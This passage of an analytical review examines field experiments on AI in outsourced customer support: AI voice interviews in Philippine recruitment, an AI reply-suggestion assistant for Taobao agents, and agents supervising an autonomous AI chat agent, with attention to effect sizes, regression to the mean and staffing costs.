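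| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.4) |
| still had the job after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |

In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Jabarian and Henkel report. They are wider if the calculation accounts for each recruiter judging many applicants, but all three still exclude zero.

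The retention figure counts everyone who applied, including those who never started work. The AI interviews led to more people starting the job, but those who started were no more likely to stay, with 82% still there a month later in both groups.

The higher offer rate lets PSG fill the same jobs from fewer applicants. At the rates in the table, finding 1,000 people who stay for at least a month takes about 21,700 applicants with human interviewers and 18,500 with Anna. The higher rate does not mean that AI interviews create entry-level jobs, because clients decide how many support agents they need.

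### How applicants reacted

Of the applicants who had a choice and made one, 78% picked the AI interviewer. This may reflect easier scheduling rather than a preference for talking to software, because the booking page told applicants that they could schedule an AI interview at their convenience but would have to fit in with a human recruiter's availability. Among people who had come to a recruitment centre in person, 69% chose AI.

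Applicants who chose Anna had slightly weaker test results, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. An employer could therefore treat the choice as a clue to ability. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, weaker applicants do worse when employers use this clue than when employers assign interviewers at random, even if applicants know what their choice reveals.

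A smaller share of applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%, or 62 of 1,880) than after a human interview (6.0%, or 22 of 368). (The paper gives smaller totals, which seem to leave out the people who reported discrimination.) With so few reports, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 5 percentage points. Jabarian and Henkel compared answers to about a dozen questions, so one difference of this size could easily arise by chance. Only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair overall.

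Applicants found Anna less natural to talk to than a human recruiter. In 5% of the AI interviews with a usable transcript, the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI. In another 7%, the software malfunctioned, for example by crashing or endlessly repeating itself. The table's results include these failures, so a more reliable system might have produced a larger gain. The voice software dates from early 2025, and newer systems probably break down less often.

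### Whether the AI interviews produced better information

Jabarian and Henkel think recruiters made more offers because the AI interviews told them more about each applicant. Half of the AI interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Applicants also had more exchanges in the AI interviews and gave fewer short acknowledgements such as "okay". In the human interviews, applicants who had more exchanges were more likely to get an offer, while those who gave more acknowledgements were less likely to get one.

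In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian says that AI is "not so magic" and attributes the better outcomes to consistency. A human recruiter may interview well in the morning but skip topics when tired in the afternoon. Differences between interviews then partly reflect how tired the recruiter was, which makes applicants harder to compare.

Anna also ended about 7% of its interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough to the office, compared with about 25% for human recruiters. Ending an interview early saves time, but it leaves less information for the final decision and may exclude some applicants whom recruiters would have accepted on a second look.

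The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the results, because PSG randomly assigned the interviewers but not the content of the interviews. The number of topics no longer predicts an offer once the analysis controls for test scores and applicants' backgrounds. A "comprehensive" interview, with at least eight topics and a natural opening and close, is still associated with a 9.5 percentage point higher chance of an offer. But Anna raised the share of such interviews by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives an increase in offers of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, at most half of what the experiment found.

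Recruiters also relied less on AI interviews than on human ones, which fits poorly with the theory that the AI interviews were more informative. Among applicants who came in person, an interview score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 9-percentage-point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, but only a 4-point higher chance after an AI interview. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the English test. They may have distrusted interviews they had not heard first-hand.

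Alternatively, recruiters may have been more lenient towards the applicants Anna interviewed. They rated 28% of the in-person applicants they had interviewed as poor, but only 15% of those Anna had interviewed. Recruiters may well judge an applicant more kindly from a recording than after a 15-minute interview they conducted themselves. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it changed both who asked the questions and whether the person making the decision had taken part in the conversation. PSG could separate the two effects by asking recruiters to judge recordings of their colleagues' interviews.

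Some 68% of people offered a job after an AI interview started it, compared with 65% after a human interview. This is some evidence that the AI interviews did not lead to more lenient hiring, since lower standards would probably have brought in people less likely to turn up for work.

### Limits of the evidence

All the results come from one company's recruitment for similar jobs over three months. PSG had a steady supply of applicants and vacancies, and its recruiters only had to decide whether each applicant was good enough. An employer choosing one specialist from a shortlist of five has to make finer judgements, and the experiment provides little evidence of how well an AI interviewer would perform in that case.

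PSG also has a commercial interest in the technology. It supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended and shortly before the paper came out, Jabarian became PSG's unpaid Chief AI Economist and renewed his research partnership with the company for five years. Jabarian and Henkel disclose this. They also registered their main outcomes in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable ones.

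One month is a short time to judge a support agent, particularly since training takes up part of it, but later data are reassuring. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that the retention advantage lasted for up to four months, and Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revised *Voice AI in Firms*, found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

Productive recruits do not necessarily give good service, however, and an interview may favour people who merely interview well. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a fluent AI interview can reward a communication style unrelated to the job. Some of that style is useful in a contact centre, where recruits mostly talk to strangers, but they must also solve problems such as billing errors. Teleperformance could check service quality by comparing the two groups of recruits on customer ratings and repeat contacts.

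### What happened to the recruiters' work

Anna, the AI interviewer, asked the questions, and human recruiters still made the hiring decisions. Among successful applicants who had applied online, the median wait for a first interview attempt was 8 hours with Anna and 12 hours with a human interviewer. But the median time from there to an offer was 6.7 days with Anna and 2.6 days with a human, because the AI interviews piled up waiting for someone to review them. The whole process, from application to first day at work, took a median of 22 days with Anna and 19 with a human, although that difference could be due to chance. Delays can lose good applicants, who often apply to several recruitment companies at once.

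Recruiters who conduct an interview themselves already know most of what they need for the decision when it ends, whereas they still have to read or listen to an AI interview. The median AI interview lasted 9.6 minutes, so listening to the whole recording would save little time over asking the questions themselves. Skimming the transcript is faster, but recruiters might miss the information that the AI interview was supposed to add.

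The financial saving is also uncertain in a low-wage country. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in the Philippines and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. At the lowest price, the system pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews, which PSG would reach within weeks, but at the highest price it never does. The AI estimates exclude any extra time recruiters spend reviewing. In PSG's high-wage markets, where a human interview costs $6.37, AI is cheaper at every price they considered.

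Because people still made the hiring decisions, recruiters kept part of their job, but probably not all of it. At 9.6 minutes each, 10,000 interviews take 1,600 hours, close to a year's work for one person. The experiment did not measure whether PSG later employed fewer recruiters. In the survey, 68% of recruiters expected AI to have a major effect on them personally, and only 12% thought the effect would be mainly good. Teleperformance's 2026 cost-cutting programme also covers recruitment.

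## AI suggestions for support agents: the first Taobao experiment

In early 2024 Alibaba tested an AI assistant on 5,940 support agents who had worked for less than a year at Taobao, its Chinese shopping platform. Xiao Ni and five colleagues, two of them Alibaba employees, analysed the results in *Generative AI in Action*. On average, the assistant made agents slightly faster and customers slightly happier. But customers of the highest-rated agents seemed to become less happy, for reasons that are still unclear.

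### How the experiment worked

Taobao's customers first talk to a chatbot, which looks up their orders and proposes a solution from a fixed list. If the solution does not help, they can ask for a human agent. The experiment covered after-sales questions, mostly about refunds and shipping fees. Agents typically handle two or three chats at a time and can search a library of standard replies.

The AI assistant combined Alibaba's Qwen language models with software trained on past chats, orders and customer records. At the start of a chat, it showed the support agent two messages, one diagnosing the problem and one proposing a solution. For example, the diagnosis might be that the customer had asked for an exchange the seller had not yet approved, and the solution might be an offer to ask the seller to hurry. The support agent could send the messages with one click, edit them first or ignore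 them.

For four weeks from 23 January 2024, 2,895 randomly chosen support agents had the assistant and the other 3,045 did not. The software that matched customers with support agents treated both groups alike. Ni and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the previous four weeks. The two groups started out almost identical, with an average rating of 3.46 out of 5 and 39% of customers coming back with the same issue within three days. The data cover about 2.56 million chats over the eight weeks, and customers rated 15% of them.

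### Having the assistant and using it

Support agents who had the assistant used its messages in only 21.5% of their chats. In 17.1% they sent a message unchanged, and in 4.4% they edited it first. About 18% of these agents never used the assistant, while 6% used it in every chat.

The effect of access is the difference between all agents who had the assistant, including those who didn't use it, and all agents who did not have it. A company that installs the tool and lets its staff choose whether to use it should expect this effect. The estimate is reliable because Alibaba assigned the assistant at random.

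Comparing users with non-users would give a misleading estimate of how using the assistant affects ratings, because support agents with low ratings used it more. Ni and colleagues instead divided the effect of access on ratings by its effect on use. Access raised ratings by 0.042 points and the share of chats with AI messages by 22.8 percentage points. The estimated gain for a support agent who goes from never using the assistant to using it in every chat is therefore 0.184 points (0.042 / 0.228).

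| Outcome | Before the experiment | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 475 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contacts within three days | 39% | no change | no change |

The percentages for time convert the logarithms in the published tables.

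Access to the assistant had small effects. It saved about 3 seconds in identifying the issue and 5 seconds over the whole chat. Ratings rose by the equivalent of one customer in 24 giving an extra star, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.08 points. By the earlier staffing arithmetic, chats 1.1% shorter would free one or two people in a team of 133. Even that may be optimistic, because support agents with the assistant did not handle noticeably more chats per day than those without it.

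The estimated effects of use assume that the assistant helps only when the support agent sends its message. But an agent might read the diagnosis, find it useful and type her own reply, which the data would count as no use. To check this, Ni and colleagues looked at agents who had the assistant but never sent its messages. They did not become faster at identifying issues, which supports the assumption. However, their ratings rose by 0.039 points, nearly as much as the average for everyone with access. The margin of error is about 0.06 points, so that rise could easily be chance, but the check gives little support to the assumption for ratings. If reading the messages also helps, the estimated effect of 0.184 is too high.

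A company also might not get the full effect by making every support agent use the assistant in every chat, because agents presumably ignored some suggestions for good reason.

### Why ratings rose but repeat contacts did not fall

Customers mostly rate how the conversation felt, but whether they contact support again depends more on what happens afterwards. If a support agent explains quickly and politely that a refund needs the seller's approval, the customer may give five stars and still contact support again two days later because the money has not arrived.

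The chats fit this explanation. Ni and colleagues divided each chat into three stages: identifying the issue, carrying out the solution and confirming the result. The assistant made support agents' messages longer and more varied only in the first stage. Customers had less to do. With AI in every chat, they would send 11% fewer pictures of their problem, write shorter messages and reply more often with just "yes" or "thanks". But to carry out the solution, the agent still had to follow Alibaba's standard procedures and often needed approval from the seller or another system.

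Zhang and Narayandas's *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (2026) reports a similar limit in an experiment with 138 support agents at another company. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, AI suggestions helped agents answer repeat complaints faster, but customers' mood barely improved. Many of these complaints came from recurring faults, such as delivery problems, that no reply could fix.

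Repeat contacts are an imperfect measure of success, since they miss customers who give up and may include people who only want to check on a refund. But the Taobao data are extensive enough to rule out a large change in this measure. Access to the AI suggestions probably raised or lowered the repeat-contact rate by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

An outsourcer paid a bonus for customer satisfaction could therefore earn more by installing such an assistant, even if it had no effect on how many customers came back.

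### Results for weaker and stronger support agents

Ni and colleagues also sorted support agents into five equal groups by their average rating in the month before the experiment.

| Group by earlier rating | Chats with AI messages | Rating before | Change among those with AI | Estimated effect of access | Effect of use × share of chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | 2.184 | +0.797 | +0.812 | 2.144 × 0.393 = 0.843 |
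| Second | 25.3% | 2.881 | +0.264 | +0.185 | 0.636 × 0.253 = 0.161 |
| Middle | 21.9% | 3.271 | +0.135 | +0.076 | 0.321 × 0.219 = 0.070 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | 3.637 | +0.029 | −0.024 | −0.126 × 0.180 = −0.023 |
| Top fifth | 18.3% | 4.008 | −0.162 | −0.283 | −1.514 × 0.183 = −0.277 |

The estimated gain is large for the lowest-rated fifth of support agents and shrinks steadily until it becomes a loss for the top fifth. The share of customers giving 1 or 2 stars fell by 21.5 percentage points for the lowest fifth and rose by 7 points for the top fifth. The top fifth still had the highest ratings at the end, but their lead was much smaller.

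The last column checks the results for consistency. The effect of use, multiplied by how often each group used the assistant, should roughly equal the effect of access, and it does. This only checks the arithmetic, because Ni and colleagues derived the effect of use from the effect of access, so an error in one would carry over into the other.

The estimated effect of using the assistant is also implausible if taken literally. Adding 2.144 to the lowest fifth's starting rating gives 4.33, so the weakest support agents would overtake the best just by using the assistant in every chat.

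The gains in speed were more modest. Every group identified issues 4% to 11% faster. Whole chats became 5.7% shorter for the lowest fifth of agents and 2.3% shorter for the middle fifth, with no clear change for the other groups.

Repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points in the top fifth and did not change noticeably elsewhere. With five groups tested, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would show an effect this clear by luck. But the increase came almost entirely from customers who returned within ten minutes, where the evidence is stronger. These customers may have lost patience, left the chat and started again.

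### How much of the pattern could be luck

Suppose an ordinary support agent has a bad month because several customers are angry about things she cannot change. Her low average rating puts her in the lowest fifth of agents. The next month her luck is normal and her ratings go up, with or without AI. The opposite happens to an agent who has had a lucky month. This effect, called regression to the mean, would produce gains at the bottom and losses at the top even if the AI assistant had no effect.

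Luck could have had a considerable effect on these starting ratings. Support agents received around 40 ratings each in the month before the experiment, and customers' ratings vary so much that luck alone would typically move an average of 40 ratings by almost 0.3 points. The effect was probably larger for the lowest fifth, who probably had fewer ratings each. The five groups' starting ratings average 3.20, while the average over all rated chats was 3.46, so the better-rated agents must have received more of the ratings.

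The usual remedy is to compare the lowest fifth of agents who had the assistant with the lowest fifth of those who did not, since both should rebound equally. The published regressions do not appear to do this, because they allow for a daily trend shared by all agents but list no separate trend for each fifth. That is probably why the calculation subtracted nothing for a rebound. In the table, ratings in the lowest fifth rose by 0.797 points among agents with the assistant, and the estimated effect is 0.812.

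By a rough estimate, if every support agent had 40 ratings, luck alone would raise the lowest fifth's average by about 0.2 points and lower the top fifth's by about 0.15. The top fifth's ratings fell by 0.16. The estimated loss is larger because ratings in general were drifting up, but luck could account for much of it. Luck is a poorer explanation for the lowest fifth's rise of 0.8 points, unless many of those agents had only a few ratings.

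*Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), a study of children telling stories with and without AI, had the same problem. The weakest storytellers gained most and the best third got slightly worse, but the study had no separate earlier test to rule out regression to the mean. Alibaba already has the data for such a test. It could sort support agents by their ratings in the first two weeks of the earlier month, then measure the change in ratings from the last two weeks of that month.

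The average effects do not have this problem, because they compare two whole groups chosen at random. The speed results for each fifth are also less prone to it, because Ni and colleagues sorted people by rating, not speed.

### Why the best support agents may have done worse

Ni and colleagues treat the decline among the top fifth of agents as real and suggest that the assistant led them to switch between chats more. With AI in every chat, the estimated time these agents spend away from a given customer rises by 27%, while it falls in the other groups. They also reply more slowly, mainly in the later stages of the chat. A customer who waits too long may lose interest or leave, which would fit the returns within ten minutes.

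This explanation is plausible, but the effect of switching seems too small. Across Taobao's chats, a 27% increase in time away is associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower and a rise in repeat contacts of about 0.5 percentage points. For the top fifth of agents, the estimated changes are a fall of 1.5 points and a rise of 4.1 percentage points. Because these associations are only correlations, switching could do more harm than they suggest, but it would have to do about thirty times as much to explain the fall in ratings. The 27% increase is also only weakly significant, and it is unclear why only the best support agents would respond to the assistant by switching more.

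Ni and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- *A heavier workload.* The top fifth handled about as many chats per day, and as many at once, as their counterparts without the assistant.
- *Worse suggestions.* The assistant's diagnosis agreed with the issue the support agent finally recorded about equally often in every fifth.
- *Harder questions.* The mix of refunds, shipping fees and other issues was similar across groups and hardly changed.
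- *Time spent checking the AI.* An earlier draft suggested that skilled support agents were busy verifying suggestions. In the later data they took 6.4 seconds to decide what to do with one, slightly less than the 7.7 seconds in the lowest fifth.
- *Relying on AI too much.* The top fifth used the assistant less than half as often as the lowest fifth.

The last of these tests is weaker than the others. A skilled support agent who uses AI in only 18% of her chats may send worse messages in those chats than she would have written herself. Ni and colleagues found that AI made the language of all five groups more informative, but they used measures like message length and word variety, which can't distinguish a thoughtful answer from a wordy one. Support agents also used the assistant almost as often when its diagnosis differed from the issue they later recorded (19% of chats) as when it matched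 (23%). This suggests that they were not very selective, although the comparison relies on matching keywords, so some of the differences may not be real. A better test would be to have reviewers judge the top fifth's messages without knowing which came from AI.

Ni and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with disrupted work but does not prove a single cause. They advise managers to tell top performers when their results get worse, which seems sensible whatever the reason. Managers could also easily let them switch the assistant off.

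### Evidence from the Philippines

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of an AI assistant in customer support. Most of the support agents were in the Philippines, according to a SiliconANGLE (2023) report on an earlier version, so the study is closer to outsourced work than the Taobao experiment. The agents helped business customers of a large software company.

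According to *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), the study covered almost 5,200 support agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant. Novices resolved up to 30% more, while the most experienced agents became barely any faster and their quality declined slightly. Ni and colleagues point out that, on average, neither the share of problems resolved nor customers' willingness to recommend the company improved. The extra resolutions therefore came from working faster, while overall quality stayed about the same.

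The 15% improvement is far larger than any at Taobao. People in the Philippine study followed the assistant more often, about 38% of the time, but that explains little of the gap. If Taobao's support agents had used their assistant in 38% of chats, the estimated effect of use implies that chats would have been only 1.6% shorter.

The kind of problem probably matters more. Technical support chats in the Philippine study lasted close to an hour, and a novice can spend much of that time looking for the cause. At Taobao, identifying the issue took 36 seconds of a chat lasting almost eight minutes, so eliminating that step entirely would shorten the chat by only 8%. To predict how much time a similar tool would save, an outsourcer should first find out how much of each contact its staff spend on diagnosis.

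The Philippine study also gives some evidence that support agents learn from the assistant. Agents who followed its suggestions more often improved faster, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the improvement held when the assistant was unavailable. This is evidence against the worry that agents merely copy answers and forget how to do the job, but those who followed the suggestions most may also have been the most eager to learn. The Taobao experiment can't show whether the assistant causes lasting learning, because it ran for only four weeks and Alibaba gave everyone the assistant the day after it ended.

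### Newcomers and their colleagues

Zhang and Narayandas also found the largest gains among new staff in their experiment, which used data from December 2020 to November 2021. Support agents got access to the AI suggestions at different, randomly chosen times. With the suggestions, they replied 22% faster on average, and their messages scored higher for empathy and information. Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that response time fell by about 70% for a brand-new agent, and likens the AI's benefit to nearly five months of experience.

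The 70% applies to a hypothetical agent on their first day, so it is a poor guide to the effect on a typical team. In a separate, simpler check, *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* divides support agents at 190 days of service. The effect on response time was only about a third larger for the newer half, though that is still a useful difference for a company with high staff turnover.

Regression to the mean might explain the results at Taobao, but it cannot explain these, because how long someone has worked in a job does not depend on how lucky they were last month. Their level of education does not depend on last month's luck either. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which an AI assistant raised the scores of less-educated participants by almost 0.4 standard deviations more than those of better-educated participants,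 for both the writing and the content of their work. With AI, the two groups were about equally good at finding the root cause of the problem they had to solve. So there is good evidence that AI assistants help beginners most, even if the size of the gain in Taobao's lowest fifth is doubtful.

However, AI does not always help the weakest workers most. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a telemarketing experiment in which software made the first contact and passed promising customers on to human sales staff. Skilled salespeople did better. Less skilled staff reported more stress, and they became slower because the customers who reached them were harder to deal with. In another experiment, small-business owners in Kenya could ask an AI system for advice. Revenue rose by about 15% for the strongest performers but fell by about 8% for the weakest, often after they followed generic advice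 such as cutting prices.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) offers a reasonable explanation for the difference. AI narrows the gap when it supplies knowledge that weaker users lack or when its answers are reliably good, but it can widen the gap when users have to judge which answers to trust. Taobao's assistant belongs mostly with the tools that narrow the gap, since it offered agents ready-made sentences about common problems such as refunds.

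Outsourced work may be moving towards the second kind. If chatbots answer the simple questions, new support agents will get mostly unusual ones, as the weaker salespeople did. An assistant's suggestions will also be less reliable for problems that rarely appear in its training data. The advantage for beginners could then shrink at a time when they need more help.

For now, an outsourcer that constantly replaces staff could save a lot of money if recruits become useful sooner. Experienced support agents have less to gain. If a newcomer with AI does the job almost as well as they do, the employer has less reason to pay extra for experience. The assistant in the Philippine study was trained on conversations by successful support agents, but it did little to help the best of them.

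The assistant may also affect morale. In a Taobao survey five months after the experiment, 71% of low performers said its suggestions were helpful, compared with 62% of high performers. *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, a related study of a meal delivery company by Zhang and Narayandas, found that AI improved the mood of agents who worked only on chat, especially newer and weaker ones, but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels. Zhang and Narayandas think work without AI felt worse by comparison. Outsourcers that move staff between chat and phone could have the same problem.

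### Applying the Taobao results to outsourced work

Taobao's chats were all written. A support agent on the phone cannot send a suggested message with one click. She has to read it, decide whether it is right and say it while the customer waits, so she may use suggestions less. But she has only one customer at a time, so if switching between chats did hurt the top fifth, that harm should not occur on the phone.

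Faster replies can also backfire in chat. Zhang and Narayandas found that customers who had just left an unsuccessful chatbot sometimes mistook a very quick human reply for another bot's, and a longer delay improved their mood. Taobao's customers also come from a chatbot, and many outsourced chats begin the same way, so an outsourcer that measures only response time could miss this problem.

About 84% of Taobao's official support agents worked from home, dealing with Chinese customers in Chinese. Agents in Manila or Bengaluru often write to customers abroad in a second language, so they may benefit more from help with wording. But they may also sit near a team leader who can answer questions, which would make the assistant less useful. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

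The participants were also new, averaging four months in the job. The "top performers" were therefore people who had done well in their first year, and the results are not direct evidence about someone with ten years' experience.

Finally, the assistant used models from 2023 and early 2024, which are far weaker than today's. A current model would probably diagnose more problems correctly, and agents might use it more often. But a better diagnosis would save at most a few seconds of a typical Taobao chat, and it would not make sellers approve more refunds. Saving more time requires software that also conducts the rest of the conversation. A second experiment at Taobao tested such software.

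## Support agents supervising an AI agent: the second Taobao experiment

In August 2024 Alibaba gave some of Taobao's support agents the extra task of supervising an AI agent that talked to customers by itself. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The AI agent made standard chats shorter, but customers rated them much lower, and a person had to take over about two-thirds of them. The support agents' other chats went slightly better than before.

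The experiment covered 647 support agents and 680,676 chats. In the first two weeks of August, everyone worked as usual. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen support agents supervised the AI agent, while the other 345 worked as before. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works for Alibaba, compared how the two groups' results changed. The participants were remote freelancers with about a year's experience on average.

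### How the job and the pay changed

Taobao's software classed only 5.8% of incoming chats as eligible, meaning that they were standard questions the AI agent might resolve alone. About 70% of the eligible chats the AI agent received concerned payments or promotions. Support agents handled the ineligible chats themselves.

In an eligible chat, the AI agent looked at the customer's orders and earlier messages to work out the problem. It asked follow-up questions, then applied Alibaba's standard procedure, a decision tree of set replies and actions. Each chat had a designated support agent, who could watch it on a separate screen while serving other customers.

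Two programs also monitored the conversation. One detected wording that suggested frustration or doubt, and the other detected requests beyond the AI agent's abilities. An alert from either program passed the chat to the support agent, who then had to finish it. The support agent could also take over without an alert.

In one example, a customer complained that a refund was 55 short. The AI agent checked the order and replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. When the customer protested, a support agent took over, found that the missing money was a service fee, and refunded it.

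Supervision took up little of the day. Of the 45 or so chats a support agent handled daily, only two or three were eligible. Support agents usually had about three chats open at once, and those who had the AI agent kept no more open than those who didn't. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on how many AI conversations one person can safely watch.

Taobao's support agents earn a fixed amount per chat, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the quality of their service. Alibaba kept this formula for ineligible chats. For eligible chats, it paid support agents per chat, whether the AI agent or a person finished it, and Wang and colleagues mention no quality multiplier. If there was none, support agents had a financial reason to focus on customers in ineligible chats, whose ratings affected their pay. Alibaba also saved little or nothing in pay when the AI agent finished a chat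 alone.

### Shorter chats, lower ratings

| Effect of having the AI agent | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the chat | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | no clear change |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Wang and colleagues report that eligible chats became 16.8% shorter, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, which converts to 15.5%.

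The fall in ratings for eligible chats is large, equivalent to two in five customers giving one star less. It is about ten times the average gain from giving support agents an AI assistant in the first Taobao experiment. The true fall could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. The lower ratings barely affected the overall average because so few chats were eligible.

The AI agent may well have left a few more problems unsolved than people did. Wang and colleagues estimate that the share of eligible chats leading to a repeat contact rose by 2.3 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 5.2. When they repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. A rise of that size would be modest, since about 43% of all chats led to a repeat contact.

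The improvement in the ineligible chats is surprising, because the AI agent had no part in them. Wang and colleagues think support agents had more attention to spare. In these chats, support agents who had the AI agent switched to another customer less often and spent 6 fewer seconds away from the chat, out of an average of about 213.

That explanation makes sense, but the effect on ratings looks too big for it. Even if the AI agent had done all the work in two or three chats a day, it would have freed about 11 minutes, or 15 seconds for each of the other chats. In the first experiment's data, a 27% increase in time away was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower. At that rate, 6 seconds less time away would raise the rating by about 0.005 points, not 0.091. Freed attention may help in ways these measures don't capture, or the true gain may be near the bottom of its plausible range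 of 0.03 to 0.16. The hourly analysis puts the gain at 0.058 points.

### Four ways an eligible chat could go

Wang and colleagues then sorted 11,069 of the AI agent's chats by whether a person took over and why. They compared each one with a similar chat that a support agent in the other group had handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
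|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the request was beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation: the software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| The support agent chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (possibly chance) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.858 |

The percentages for length again convert the published logarithms.

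In technical escalations, customers waited longer, but human agents solved the problem about as often as if they had handled the chat from the start, and customers were just as satisfied.

The AI agent's success depended heavily on the kind of question. The published breakdown of topics implies that it finished about 46% of payment chats, 25% of promotion chats and only 8% of after-sales chats without a human taking over. After-sales questions, where it did worst, made up nearly half of Taobao's total volume.

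Two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that nobody took over, and less than a fifth came from emotional escalations. Handling angry customers better after a takeover would therefore reverse only a small part of the fall. These figures come from multiplying each group's change in rating by its share of chats, which gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the main analysis.

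Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings in unescalated chats to the AI agent's style, because these customers came back no more often than those served by people. They may be right, but some customers may have disliked the answer itself, or been annoyed in ways the monitoring software did not detect. Reviewers could check this by rewriting a sample of the AI agent's replies in a support agent's style and asking customers to rate both versions.

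### How far to trust the comparisons

Alibaba randomly chose which support agents got the AI agent, but escalation was not random, so the figures for the four groups depend on matching. Wang and colleagues paired chats by the type of problem, the customer's history, the support agent's earlier results, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was.

All of these describe the start of the chat, whereas the four groups depend on what happened later. Even if the AI agent served customers exactly as well as people do, some customers would still get angry during the chat. On average, they would give lower ratings and make more repeat contacts than everybody who had started in a similar mood. Part of the poor result for emotional escalations must therefore come from selecting customers who got angry, and the published figures don't show how much.

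Unescalated chats are those in which the software detected no problem, so they should have received better ratings than average. Their ratings were much lower, which makes it more likely that customers disliked dealing with the AI agent. The 48% saving in time is probably too high, because easy chats are short whoever handles them.

Alibaba could make a fairer comparison with data it already has. It could run the frustration detector on the chats that people handled alone, find the customers who became equally annoyed, and see how those chats ended.

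### Why late takeovers of angry customers went badly

Emotional alerts came late. Judging by the average number of exchanges, the AI agent and the customer had gone back and forth roughly seven times before a support agent took over, compared with about three in technical escalations. By then the customer had often repeated the problem and received several unhelpful answers, so the support agent had to calm the customer as well as fix the original problem.

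When support agents chose to step in, they did so after about four exchanges, while customers were still only moderately annoyed. Repeat contacts fell by 3.2 points in those chats but rose by 6.0 points in emotional escalations. That gap of about nine points is too large to be due to chance, though support agents may have picked problems they knew they could solve. The evidence from ratings is weaker. Ratings fell by 0.52 points in one group and 0.93 in the other, but each figure is based on a few hundred ratings, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

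Ratings evidently depend on the type of problem as well as on how early the support agent takes over. They fell by half a point when support agents chose to step in, but did not fall after technical escalations, which also came early.

Wang and colleagues argue that support agents also tried less hard with customers who were already angry. They compare this to learned helplessness, in which people and animals stop trying when they believe nothing they do will help. After an emotional escalation, support agents sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 in the other takeovers. Based on a language model's scoring of their messages, 44% communicated proactively, for instance by explaining something before the customer asked, compared with 57% in the other groups. The agents also looked for less information and offered slightly worse solutions, but showed just as much empathy.

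This is reasonable evidence that support agents did less, but weak evidence that they had given up, partly because nobody asked them what they were thinking. An 11% drop in messages is small, and an angry customer may leave before the support agent has finished. Support agents replied after 21 seconds on average, compared with 20 in technical escalations, a difference that could be due to chance. They also wrote a much smaller share of the whole conversation (43% compared with 65%), but that mostly reflects how long the AI agent had already been talking.

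The lack of a quality bonus could have reduced effort too, but it can't explain why agents put less effort into helping angry customers than others, because the same pay applied to every eligible chat. The experiment did not test whether more effort would have improved these conversations.

The obvious remedy is a more sensitive alert, but one that goes off at the first sign of annoyance would also interrupt chats that the AI agent would have finished, leaving support agents less time for other customers. Alibaba could find a good setting by randomly varying the alert's sensitivity.

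### Specialised supervisors or mixed roles

The support agents in the experiment supervised the AI agent and also served their own customers. Wang and colleagues compare this arrangement with one in which some people only supervise and others only handle the remaining chats.

A specialist who only watched AI chats would probably notice trouble sooner, because she could read each conversation as it developed. She would also have more practice at stepping in. At Taobao, a support agent watching an AI chat typically had two other customers waiting for her to reply, and their ratings affected her pay, which probably explains why she often waited for the alert.

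The main drawback of the job is its effect on the specialists, who would gradually lose touch with the products and procedures they need to know when the AI agent gets stuck. They would also meet far more customers whom the AI agent had already upset. At the rates in the experiment, a specialist who supervised 45 chats a day would take over about 29 of them, including four emotional escalations, whereas a support agent in a mixed role handled one emotional escalation every four or five days.

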